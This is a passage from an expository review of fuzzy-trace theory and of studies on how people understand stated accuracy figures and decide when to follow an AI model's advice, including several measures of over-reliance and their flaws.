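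The last row is a problem for fuzzy-trace theory. When both descriptions are complete, the certain option means that some people are saved and some are not. One categorical comparison favours the certain option and another favours the gamble, so they should cancel out and leave no framing effect. Earlier studies mostly found none, but they typically had fewer than 100 people making this comparison. DeKay's study had 477, and the effect was smaller than usual but clearly present. So the some-or-none distinction accounts for much of the framing effect, but something else also contributes.

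### Losing track of overlapping groups

Fuzzy-trace theory also explains denominator neglect, in which people choose a bowl for its nine red beans and overlook the other 91, as confusion between overlapping classes. Reyna, in *How People Make Decisions That Involve Risk*, describes reasoning about risk as vulnerable to interference from such overlap. To judge the chance of winning, a player has to count the red beans twice, once as winners and once as part of the total. Comparing only the number of red beans in each bowl is easier.

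Children make a simpler version of this mistake. When shown more cows than horses and asked whether there are more cows or more animals, a child may answer "cows". According to the theory, as set out in *The class inclusion question*, the child understands that cows and horses are both animals, but the difference between their numbers is more noticeable, so the child compares cows with horses instead. An adult can answer without counting because they know that a group can't be smaller than one of its parts.

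The physicians who misjudged positive mammograms in Eddy's study may also have lost track of the right group, because women who have cancer and test positive belong to both the group with cancer and the group with positive tests. If so, someone can know how to calculate a proportion and still use the wrong total, which would explain why training doesn't prevent the error. It doesn't explain why denominator neglect is more common among less numerate people, but skill with numbers probably helps people keep the groups apart.

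### "Why not take a risk?"

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but many patients with colds and similar infections want them. Broniatowski, Klein and Reyna found that 76% of patients in an inner-city emergency department endorsed the gist "why not take a risk". This was distinct from not knowing the difference between viruses and bacteria, the obvious explanation, which teaching could address. Many of the patients had some correct knowledge, though misconceptions remained.

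In categorical terms, the choice is like the disease problem described as deaths. The patient stays sick without antibiotics, but with them may either stay sick or get better. This is true whether the chance of getting better is 2% or 40%, so teaching patients that the chance is small would not change the gist. Reyna and colleagues report that physicians' thinking also reflected this gist, even when they knew the drugs were unlikely to help.

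The gist is accurate but omits the harm that antibiotics can do. Reyna and colleagues propose replacing it with one in which the patient trades a bad problem for the possibility of still having it or getting a worse one, such as antibiotic resistance.

Independent evidence points the same way, but not decisively. *A mixed methods study to understand patient expectations for antibiotics* reports a survey in which people generally knew what antibiotics do and what the risks of resistance are, yet 19.5% would expect a prescription for a cold or flu and 16.9% would ask for one. But those who expected a prescription may not have had this knowledge, and people who had never attended university or technical college were more likely to expect antibiotics. In focus groups, people who wanted antibiotics often said the drugs help them feel better, which is a factual mistake. The study also suggests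 that patients may not like leaving the doctor empty-handed, which is unrelated to how they store probabilities.

Questionnaires also make it hard to tell whether a gist caused a decision. A patient who wants antibiotics for some other reason may agree with "why not take a risk" because it sounds like a good justification. Experiments that change the gist provide better evidence. Reyna and Mills ran a randomised trial of sex education in which one group of adolescents learned that the chance of catching HIV from a single encounter is low, but also that "it only takes once". This group did better than a control group on 17 of 26 outcomes, and on nine outcomes it improved more than students who took an existing, successful course without the gist material. The behaviour was self-reported, but the result is still striking because the group had also been taught that the probabilities were low.

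The way researchers ask about risk can reverse its apparent relationship with behaviour. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, an article about financial scams, summarises earlier research on risk-taking. People who see a risk in categorical terms tend to take it less often, but those who give a higher numerical estimate of their own risk tend to take it more often. The numerical result makes sense because people who take many risks are right to estimate a higher chance of harm. A researcher who used only the numerical question might conclude that knowing about a danger encourages people to take the risk.

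### How this differs from other explanations

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people can know a probability and still not make good use of it, because knowing that a risk is 5% doesn't tell them whether 5% is a lot. For example, people shouldn't treat a 25% chance of rain and a 25% chance of breast cancer as the same risk, even though the number is the same. The numeracy-deficit view instead holds that people make poor decisions about risks because they can't process the numbers. Many people do have this trouble, but the view also implies that a patient who can do the sums should make good use of the answer.

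The two views also disagree about which answers count as mistakes. Some people say the chance of an event is "50-50" because it will either happen or not. A numeracy researcher would usually call this a misunderstanding of probability. Reyna and colleagues call it an alternative perspective, in which the person is reporting a categorical gist. They may be right about what the person means, but if the real chance is 2%, then 50% is still badly wrong as a probability, and anyone who acted on it could pay far too much to avoid the event.

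Standard dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and usually attribute errors to System 1. *Individual differences in competent consumer choice* describes a version for numbers, in which people use System 1 to judge roughly how large a number is and System 2 to calculate. Fuzzy-trace theory also has two processes, but gist is the more advanced one. In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) argues that people rely more on gist as they grow up or gain experience in a field, and that some biases grow with this reliance.

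If framing effects come from gist, experienced professionals could be worse than students at resisting them, whereas they should be better if the cause is hasty thinking. Reyna, Chick and colleagues reported in 2014 that intelligence agents showed larger decision biases than college students did. A theory based on haste wouldn't have predicted this result, but the result doesn't prove that gist was responsible, because agents and students differ in many ways besides experience.

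### Can anyone state the gist in advance?

Critics can fairly complain that the theory is too flexible. "Why not take a risk?" favours taking an antibiotic, but "no risk is better than some risk", another categorical gist used in studies of risk-taking, favours refusing it because antibiotics can have side effects. A researcher who chooses between these gists after seeing what the patient does can explain either decision.

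A similar problem arises in the framing experiments, even though researchers control the wording. The published theory did not settle how people rank "some people will not be saved" against "no people will be saved", so DeKay had to write three versions of it. The first followed statements by Broniatowski and Reyna, which implied that saving nobody was the better outcome, and that is hard to believe. The second treated the two outcomes as equal, and the third ranked saving nobody as worse. All three predicted people's choices reasonably well, but none explained the framing effect that remained when the descriptions were complete.

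Other theories make many of the same predictions without relying on gist. The explicated valence account scores each option by whether its description mentions good outcomes, bad ones or both. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes the evaluative polarity account, in which people choose the option whose wording sounds more pleasant. DeKay got the best overall results from a valence account that treats "400 people will not be saved" as less bad than "no people will be saved". This version also explained the remaining framing effect. But DeKay added the adjustment after planning the study and estimated its size from the same data. The adjustment also worked on two earlier samples, which makes it more credible, but supporters of fuzzy-trace theory could reasonably ask to revise their theory in the same way.

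They mainly reply that researchers can measure gists separately from decisions. Panels of patients and clinicians have written down the gist of complex medical information, and researchers can ask people which gists they agree with before seeing what they choose. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions*, for instance, describes asking people to rate the overall risk of a flu vaccine as none, low, medium or high. Reyna and colleagues also argue that informed people mostly arrive at a few shared gists, but concede that researchers still need more reliable ways to identify them.

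The reply works best where someone has taken the measurements. The zero part of a gamble is stated in the wording, and the theory's prediction about it has held up well. But the gist of "50% accurate" depends on what the reader thinks a good program would achieve, so it can't be determined from the wording alone.

### Reading a model's output

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the theory to this problem, using the example of a model that puts the chance of rain at 6.1342%. A person planning a day at the beach might remember both the exact figure and the gist, "essentially no chance of rain", and go. A meteorologist who looked at how the model reached the figure might notice signs of a cold front, conclude that there was "some chance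 of rain", and do something else.

Broniatowski distinguishes an interpretation, which tells users what an output means for their purposes, from an explanation, which tells them how the system produced it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car has detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take it to a mechanic. Broniatowski argues that most users need interpretations, and that people differ in how well they can work one out from technical detail. He bases these claims on earlier psychology and does not test them on users of a model.

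Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, collected data from users. Their example is a model with an F1-score of 0.66. The F1-score combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of real positives that it finds. The verbatim representation is "0.66". A categorical gist might be that the model is "predictive" or "not predictive", and an ordinal gist might be that it is better or worse than another model. Anyone unfamiliar with F1-scores would struggle to derive either gist from the number.

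Participants tried out software for building prediction models and rated statements such as "I can make sense of what the system's results are saying". Of 86 people recruited, 43 completed at least one test and 38 also completed the questionnaires on personal traits. Answers about making sense of the results clustered separately from answers about how the system had produced them, as Broniatowski's distinction would suggest. Scores on two numeracy tests and a test of cognitive reflection also clustered together, and people who scored higher on this cluster said they could make better sense of the results.

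This is weak evidence about laypeople and poor models. The study had 38 participants, which is very few for a statistical method that sorts 39 survey items into clusters, and about half of them already used machine learning or other AI tools at work. Participants also rated their own understanding and nobody checked it, so someone who confidently misread 0.66 would have scored well.

*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (2024) cites the 2020 preprint, which has a similar subject, as a pilot study, but isn't its published version. It reports a new experiment with 205 online workers and a different system, Information Tracer, which displays statistics about how a web link has spread on social media. Each worker looked at one of three links and rated how likely it was to be part of a coordinated misinformation campaign.

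All the workers read a tutorial on how the system calculated its statistics. In half the conditions, the tutorial also had a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what the statistics meant for the decision. It said, for example, that a link with a high "breakout score" had spread across several platforms, that this might indicate a campaign, and that most links score 1 or lower. The section widened the gap between workers' ratings of the link that was clearly not coordinated and their ratings of the other two. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. Workers who read the section were also more suspicious of a link with mixed statistics, which fits the idea that they were sorting links into "possibly a campaign" and "not a campaign".

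The bottom-line section simplified the facts but also added to them. It told workers that a high score was a warning sign, while the basic tutorial gave no guidance on how to judge a link. The experiment therefore shows that people use a number better when they know what it is for, which few would dispute, but it doesn't show that gist works better than other ways of telling them. The longer tutorial also took more time to read, and the researchers couldn't measure how long people spent on it.

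More numerate workers were better at copying the exact statistics and more likely to say that they could make sense of the output. Their numeracy had no detectable correlation with their ratings across all three links, but that correlation couldn't reveal good judgment, because a good judge would rate one link high and another low. The result therefore doesn't show that they knew the numbers but didn't use them. The workers who said they could make sense of the output did distinguish better between the links, though the researchers ran that analysis only after seeing their other results.

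The bigger limitation for studying reliance is that the researchers used Information Tracer's own statistics to classify the links and so determine the right answers. Workers were therefore judged on whether they read the system as its designers intended, and the experiment could not detect when a worker followed the system even though it was wrong.

### Could "50% accurate" become "it may help"?

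Fuzzy-trace theory suggests how people might understand that a model has low accuracy and still follow it, though this is a conjecture that none of these studies tested. Someone who reads that a program is 50% accurate might remember the figure correctly, along with a gist such as "this system has been tested" or "it may help". An unsure worker would then be choosing between guessing alone and using something that may help. As with the antibiotic, the size of the chance would have little effect on the decision.

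The same figure could just as easily produce the gist "this program gets things wrong" or "this is no better than guessing", and then people would ignore the program. Researchers cannot currently predict from the theory which gist people will form, so the conjecture is useful only if they measure the gist first. They could show participants the accuracy figure, ask them to recall it, and ask which gist they agree with, before showing them any of the program's predictions. If the conjecture is right, people who agree that the program "may help" should follow it more often, even when they remember the 50% exactly and do well on a numeracy test. Adding the words "the same as tossing a coin" should also make people follow it less without improving their memory of the number.

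## When is it a mistake to follow a low-accuracy model?

Someone who reads "50% accurate" and concludes that a program "may help" is being generous to it, but whether following it is a mistake depends on how often she would be right without it. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose that people rely on a model appropriately if they accept its recommendation when they can expect it to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. They call this strategy-graded reliance because they judge a decision by what the person could expect beforehand, not by how the case turned out.

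### Comparing the model with the person

The table shows what happens when people always follow a model on questions with two possible answers.

| Person alone | Model | Change from always following (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | +9 |
| 75% | 60% | −15 |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 0 |
| 50% (guessing) | 30% | −20 |

Few people would call a 60% model good, but it is worth following for someone who is barely better than a coin. Such people exist. In Lai and Tan's study, workers without any help judged 51.1% of the hotel reviews correctly, according to Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*. Workers who read that the program was 50% accurate could therefore expect to lose about one percentage point by always following it. (The program was really right 87% of the time, so they would have gained about 36.)

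If the two answers are equally common, as in the hotel study, a model that is right half the time carries no information. A model that is right only 30% of the time is more useful, provided people know its accuracy, because they can always give the opposite answer and be right 70% of the time. A short run of errors isn't enough to justify doing this, since a model that tosses a coin will get three or fewer out of ten right about 17% of the time. Knowing that a model is usually wrong also helps much less when there are more options. If a model is right 10% of the time on questions with four options, a person who rules out its answer and guesses among the other three will be right only 30% of the time.

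### Following the model some of the time

Most people follow a model on some cases and not on others. Suppose a model has accuracy *a* and a person's answer matches the model's in a share *f* of cases, regardless of whether the model is right. She is right when she follows correct advice, which happens in a share *af* of cases, and when she goes against wrong advice, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*). Her accuracy is therefore

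af + (1 − a)(1 − f).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give the example of a person who follows a 70% accurate model 70% of the time. She is right in 49% of cases by following it and in another 9% by overriding it, or 58% in total. If the model is only 50% accurate and she can't tell its good advice from its bad, her accuracy is 0.5*f* + 0.5(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of cases in which she follows it. This equals 0.5 however often she follows the model.

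The formula can also be written as (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*f*. With a 60% model, following it on another 10% of cases adds two percentage points, so a person with no knowledge of her own should follow it every time. She would be right in only 52% of cases if she followed it 60% of the time, though that may seem more sensible. Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless define over-reliance as following a model more often than it is right. Their definition suits people who can spot the model's errors, because getting every case right requires following a 60% model on exactly 60% of cases. But a person who can't spot the errors and always follows the model would wrongly be classed as over-reliant.

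The calculation is different for people who know something about the task. Someone who is right 75% of the time and ignores a model that is right 60% of the time will still match its answers in 55% of cases, if their errors are unrelated. The formula would put this person's accuracy at 51% instead of 75%, because it doesn't account for the two agreeing more often when the model is right.

### When the person and the model disagree

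Advice can change a person's answer only when it differs from her own. Suppose again that she is right 75% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent.

- She is right and the model is wrong in 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of cases.
- She is wrong and the model is right in 0.25 × 0.60 = 15% of cases.

When she and the model disagree, she should keep her answer, because she has about a 67% chance of being right. That chance is about 82% when they agree, so a disagreement is still a reason to check her answer again if she has time.

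Errors are often not independent, because a person and the model may misjudge the same reviews. This changes the odds, but she is still more likely to be right when they disagree. On a two-option question, the share of cases that only she gets right is always 15 percentage points larger than the share that only the model gets right, because that is the difference between their accuracies. If they disagreed on only 25% of cases, she alone would be right on 20% of all cases and the model alone on 5%, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in her favor.

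However, an average can hide large differences between cases. Suppose a person knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and guesses the other 50, getting 25 of those right. Her accuracy is 75%. If the model is right on 60% of each group of questions, she should ignore it on the questions she knows and follow it on the rest. She will then get 80 right, more than she or the model would alone. So a person can sensibly follow a model that is less accurate than she is overall, as long as she knows when she is guessing.

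Fok and Weld describe other information that people can use to decide case by case whether to follow a model. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it goes wrong there. Someone who knows that a model rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive answers and check only its negative ones. Even a terrible model can help if its answers are easy to check. In one example, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy and has a model that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always recognise when the model is right, she can use those answers and work out the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

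### Why a 98% accurate model can be useless

Comparing a person with a model by accuracy can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other, as in the earlier example of a program that calls every review genuine. Computer scientists call this uneven split class imbalance. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a model that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but misses all 20.

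A second model correctly flags 15 of the 20 ill patients and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 healthy ones. It makes 54 errors, compared with 20 for the model that always predicts "no", and its accuracy is only 94.6%. Most doctors would still prefer it. If missing an ill patient is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the model that always predicts "no" causes 20 × 50 = 1,000 units of harm, and the second model causes 5 × 50 + 49 = 299. The more accurate model is better only if the two kinds of error are about equally bad.

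Of the 64 patients the second model flags, just 15, or 23%, are ill. Anyone who expects 94.6% of them to be ill is neglecting the base rate. But only 2% of all the patients are ill, so a 23% chance is a good reason for another test, even if not for surgery.

### Measuring reliance by what it costs

Decision theory deals with unequal errors by giving each outcome a payoff. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to people who choose between their own first answer and a model's. Its "reliance level" is effectively the switch fraction. The paper then compares people's payoffs with those a perfectly rational person would have received.

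The rational baseline is the expected score from always following the model or never following it, whichever is higher. The rational benchmark is the highest expected score possible from using the available information to choose the better answer in each case. For the person who knows 50 answers and guesses 50, with one point per correct answer, the baseline is 75 and the benchmark is 80.

Guo and colleagues then divide any shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. The model in this example disagrees with the person on 20 of the questions she knows and on 25 of those she guesses, and ideally she would follow it on just those 25. Consider two people who do something else:

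- Ann follows the model on all 25 guesses and also on ten questions she knew. She scores 70. Nobody who followed the model on 35 disagreements could expect to do better, so her whole loss of ten points comes from following it too often. This is reliance loss.
- Beth follows it on 15 guesses and ten questions she knew. She can expect to score 68. She follows the model exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong places, so her loss of 12 points is all discrimination loss.

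Ann would benefit from a warning to follow the model less. Beth needs help recognising which of her answers to keep, which a general warning might not provide. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. That gap is five points here, so Ann's loss is 2.0 and Beth's is 2.4.

Measuring how much a person's level of reliance worsens their decisions also avoids treating harmless reliance as a mistake. If a person is guessing and the model is no better than chance, they will do equally well on average however much they rely on it, so no amount of reliance is too much or too little.

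Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the AI more than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, workers would have done better by always following the program in every condition that Guo and colleagues analysed, and a perfectly rational person could have done only slightly better than that.

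The benchmark is hard to estimate. Nearly every hotel review is different, so researchers can't observe how often the program is right about identical reviews. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the outcomes in the data as though a rational person could have foreseen them, which sets the benchmark too high and can make people look worse at telling good advice from bad. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that people pick one of the two answers, so it doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a price, where they can choose a figure in between.

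### Why following wrong advice isn't always a mistake

Many studies use a simpler test, counting how often people follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance, which the review describes as accepting incorrect advice. Fok and Weld call this approach outcome-graded and object that it can lead to different verdicts on identical decisions. Suppose a model recommends lending to two applicants with the same details, and one repays while the other defaults. By this test, a loan officer who followed both recommendations relied on the model appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, though she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

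The results become odder as the model improves. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time always follows a model that is right 90% of the time. If she can't spot the model's errors, this is her best choice, even though she follows all of its wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues argue that the measure can even mislead researchers. Suppose people see 100 recommendations from the same model, and follow 80 of the 90 right ones and nine of the ten wrong ones. On two-option questions, they get 81 answers right, nine fewer than if they had always followed the model. But they accept 90% of the wrong advice and reject only 11% of the right advice, so a researcher looking at these rates might decide to make them more sceptical. They would then do even worse, unless they learned to tell right advice from wrong.

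Outcome-based measures also classify bad decisions as appropriate reliance when they happen to work out. This occurs if the person with 75% accuracy replaces a well-founded answer with one from a model that is 60% accurate, and the model's answer happens to be correct.

Still, the measure is easy to calculate, and it is reasonable when people could have noticed the error. Someone who accepts a maze route that plainly crosses a wall has made a mistake, however good the program usually is. Following wrong advice is also more likely to be a bad decision when people know the model is poor, though someone who would otherwise guess may lose nothing by following it.

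### What each measure misses

Papers define "over-reliance" differently. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer, and she keeps it. The traditional classification in Raees and Papangelis's review counts this as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. But the formula in their appendix counts only cases where the advice led people to change a right answer to a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experiment on class imbalance and base-rate neglect, excludes cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on her own judgment.

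Ten of the 22 papers use relative AI reliance, and nine also use relative self-reliance. Both measures cover only the cases where the person at first disagreed with the program. The worker who at first disagreed with the program on eight of 20 reviews switched on three. Suppose the program was right on five of those eight, and she switched on two of the five. Her relative AI reliance is then 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. If she switched on one of the other three reviews and kept her own answer on two, her relative self-reliance is 2 ÷ 3 = 67%.

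| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all answers | Whether the advice made any difference |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the model's ÷ all answers | Whether the person would have given the same answers alone |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | Whether switching was a good idea |
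| Wrong advice followed | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations | Whether the person could have known |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the model was right at first | How often the person switched to wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | How often the person rejected right advice |
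| Reliance and discrimination loss | Shortfall from the best expected payoff, in two parts | Why the person chose badly |

Reporting relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together fills the most obvious gap in each, but both measures still depend on outcomes. A person who is guessing and always switches to a model that is 90% accurate scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. The zero makes her look bad at relying on herself, even though her own answers were only guesses.

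Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish right advice from wrong and how willing they are to take advice at all. In the ten datasets they analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. People were reluctant to switch and only modestly better than chance at knowing when to. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases and only the person in 13%, so people would on average have done better to switch every time they disagreed. However, the AIs in these datasets were fairly good, with an average accuracy of 77%.

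The same habits could do harm with a poor model. When the person with 75% accuracy disagrees with a model that has 60% accuracy, she is right twice as often as the model is. Its advice therefore improves her accuracy only if she switches to its answer at more than twice the rate when it is right as when it is wrong. If she switched 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, she would be right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than without the advice.

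## Do people rely less on a model when told that its accuracy is low?

People usually rely less on a model when told that its accuracy is low, but they reduce their reliance by less than the figure justifies. In one experiment, people followed a model more when told its accuracy was low than when given no accuracy figure.

### The hotel reviews

Lai and Tan worked with 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor, and half were fakes that online workers had written for an earlier study. The program used 80% of the reviews to learn which words help tell fakes from genuine ones. Five workers in every condition then judged each of the remaining 320 reviews.

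Some workers saw only the program's verdict. Others also read "It has an accuracy of approximately 87%", or the same sentence with 70%, 60% or 50% instead. The verdicts were the same in every group, and 87% of them were right.

| What workers saw | Reviews they judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The program's verdict, with no accuracy figure | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
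| The verdict, with the program's ten most important words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The verdict and the true accuracy figure of 87% | 74.6% |

The groups told that the program's accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50% all scored between 61.9% and 74.6%. Agreement with the program fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. Workers told that it was 50% accurate still followed it significantly more often than workers given no figure.

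These differences are easier to judge as rates of agreement with the program. Workers who saw no accuracy figure scored 61.9%, which means they agreed with the program on about 66% of reviews if they followed its right and wrong verdicts equally often. The same calculation gives 80% for the group with highlighted words, whose measured agreement was 78.7%, so it slightly overestimates agreement. People who ignored the program would have agreed with it on about half the reviews. The verdict alone therefore had a modest influence, which left plenty of room for an accuracy figure to increase it.

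Lai and Tan concluded that any statement of accuracy, high or low, makes people trust a program more, which they linked to people's difficulty with numbers. For another group, they added "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" to the 50% figure. Agreement with the program was about 10% lower than with the 50% figure alone and no longer differed significantly from agreement with no figure. Because the low figure was false, taking it more seriously lowered the workers' accuracy by about 7%.

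### Did the workers misread the number?

A worker who knows she can only guess does best to follow the program every time, whether it is 60%, 70% or 87% accurate. So the small drop in agreement from the 87% group to the 60% group isn't evidence that workers misunderstood the figures, since workers who understood them perfectly might not have shown any drop.

It is less certain whether the workers knew they were guessing. At the end, they chose one of four ranges to estimate how many reviews they had judged correctly. About 42% chose the right range, 40% guessed too low and 18% too high, so most were not overconfident. But how often a worker with good numeracy would agree with the program still depends on how accurate she thought she was. If she believed she could judge 65% of reviews correctly unaided, she should have followed the program that was 70% accurate and overruled the one that was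 60% accurate.

It is harder to explain why workers agreed more with a program described as 50% accurate than with one whose accuracy wasn't given. A worker who would otherwise guess loses nothing by following a 50% program, but she has no reason to follow it more than a program of unknown accuracy. Misreading 50% as "fairly good" would explain the rise, but so would an effect unrelated to numbers. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random and showed no accuracy figure, workers agreed with the program on 73.4% of reviews, significantly more than when they saw only its verdict. The highlighting may simply have made the program look as though it had analysed the review, and a statement about accuracy could similarly make workers think somebody had tested the program.

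The workers also had some evidence that the program was more than 50% accurate, because they saw its verdicts on the three practice reviews and then learned the right answers. These reviews came from the set that the program had learned from, where such programs usually do better than on new cases. A program that guessed at random would get all three right only one time in eight. A worker who saw the program get all three right could reasonably have doubted the 50% figure, which was in fact too low.

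The effect of adding "5 out of 10 times" is the best support for Lai and Tan's reading, because the extra words gave workers no new information. But 50% is one of the easiest percentages to turn into a count. Natural frequencies are also usually thought to help by making it easier to see which groups are subsets of others, which doesn't apply to a single proportion. The longer sentence may have worked by making workers think of the program's mistakes, or just by mentioning its poor accuracy twice. Lai and Tan could have distinguished between these explanations by showing a group the 50% figure twice, or by telling a group that the program was no better than a coin flip.

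Lai and Tan would also have needed a numeracy test to tell whether misreading caused the rise. If it did, the rise should be largest among workers who score badly on the test and small or absent among those who score well. They found no clear link between education and performance, but they looked for one only in the conditions without false figures, and education is a poor measure of numeracy.

### Do people give low probabilities too much weight?

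There is a more specific theory of how people might misjudge an accuracy figure. In prospect theory, people don't weight an outcome by its exact probability. They give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the weight *w* of a probability *p* is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ determines how strongly people distort the probabilities. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gambles with gains. With that value, a 20% chance gets a weight of

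0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.873)^1.64 ≈ 0.26

and so counts for more than it should. An 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61.

The formula implies that the wording of an accuracy figure could matter. If people apply it to "correct 80%", they give a weight of 0.61 to the program being right. If they apply it to "incorrect 20%", they give a weight of 0.26 to the program being wrong, which leaves 0.74 for it being right. The program would therefore look better when it is described by its errors. A simple framing effect would do the opposite, since people usually prefer options described in terms of success.

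Probability weighting might explain why people follow a very poor model, since they would give its small chance of being right more weight than they should. But the theory describes choices between gambles, in which people weigh a chance against an amount of money, whereas someone deciding whether a review is fake compares the model's chance of being right with their own.

The formula always gives a larger weight to a larger probability, so if people distort the program's accuracy and their own in the same way, the more accurate of the two still gets the larger weight. Someone who thinks she is right 60% of the time won't prefer a program that is right 20% of the time just because she treats 20% as 26%. Distortion could change her choice only if she applied it to the program's figure and not to her own, and even then only if the two figures were close.

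Probability weighting doesn't explain the hotel result either. With γ at 0.61, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42, so workers should have undervalued a program with a stated accuracy of 50%. People overvalue only chances below about a third, and a program choosing between two options with an accuracy that low would be less accurate than a coin flip.

Lai and Tan didn't ask workers how accurate they thought the program was. Asking would have tested both explanations, misreading and probability weighting, more directly.

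### When the low figure is true

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) avoided false accuracy figures by building advisers that really were poor. Its 545 American participants each read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Only the real one has to answer the judges' questions truthfully. Participants guessed which contestant was the real one in each transcript, so random guesses would be right a third of the time.

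The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 74 of 132 transcripts. Each participant saw five transcripts, which Bhattacharya and colleagues selected so that the AI was right on one, two or three of them. After making their own guesses, participants saw the AI's guess for each transcript and chose which of the two to submit. They earned three dollars if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was right, whereas Lai and Tan paid two cents per review.

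Half the participants knew only that an AI had also made guesses. The other half also read how well it had done, for example that it was right "in one of the five sets, which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate". The table gives switches as a share of all transcripts, including those where the person and the AI already agreed. The last two columns show how much participants' accuracy changed after they saw the AI's guesses.

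| AI's accuracy | People's own accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Change in accuracy when hidden (points) | Change in accuracy when shown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | −5 | +0.4 |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | −2 | +2 |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | about +10 | about +10 |

Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy switched answers about equally often whether it was high or low. Telling them made them switch significantly less often when the accuracy was 20% or 40%, but made no clear difference when it was 60%. It also prevented the harm done by the 20% AI, which significantly reduced participants' accuracy, by five percentage points, when they weren't told. The two-point changes in participants' accuracy with the 40% AI were not statistically significant, as one would expect when the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

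Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people expected. Participants who hadn't seen the AI's accuracy estimated, on average, that it had got about three of the five right. An accuracy of 20% or 40% was therefore lower than people expected, while 60% was about what they expected. Participants gave these estimates at the end of the experiment, when they might have been justifying their earlier choices, so the researchers ran extra groups of 30 people who gave an estimate before seeing any of the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 if it was correct. These people also expected about three out of five.

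Estimating the adviser's accuracy first significantly changed how often people with the worst adviser switched, although nobody had told them anything new. Apparently, thinking about how accurate an adviser might be is enough to change how people use it.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also links expected accuracy to reliance. Participants looked at photographs and estimated the chance that each person was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. Those who believed the AI was more accurate gave it more weight. Someone who thought it was right 80% of the time gave it about 0.07 more weight than someone who thought it was right 60% of the time, where the weights on the AI's judgment and the person's own add up to 1. People who were more confident in their own judgment gave the AI less weight. These are correlations, and people who already like AI advice may both use it more and believe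 it is more accurate. In the game-show experiment, by contrast, Bhattacharya and colleagues decided at random who saw the accuracy figure, so the figure itself caused the drop in switching.

### Why did some people still switch to a 20% adviser?

Even when participants knew that the AI had got only one of the five right, they switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts. They could switch only when they disagreed with the AI, which a random guesser would do on about two-thirds of three-option questions, so they probably switched on about a fifth of the occasions when they could. When a guesser disagrees with an adviser that is right 20% of the time, her own answer has a 40% chance of being right, so switching without any other reason would halve her chance.

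But participants knew that the AI had got exactly one of these five transcripts right, and some may have switched because they were trying to work out which one. The 14% switch rate is an average of 0.7 switches per person, no more than such a search would produce. Switching also didn't lower their accuracy. The remaining switches therefore don't show that people misread the figure, though some people may have.

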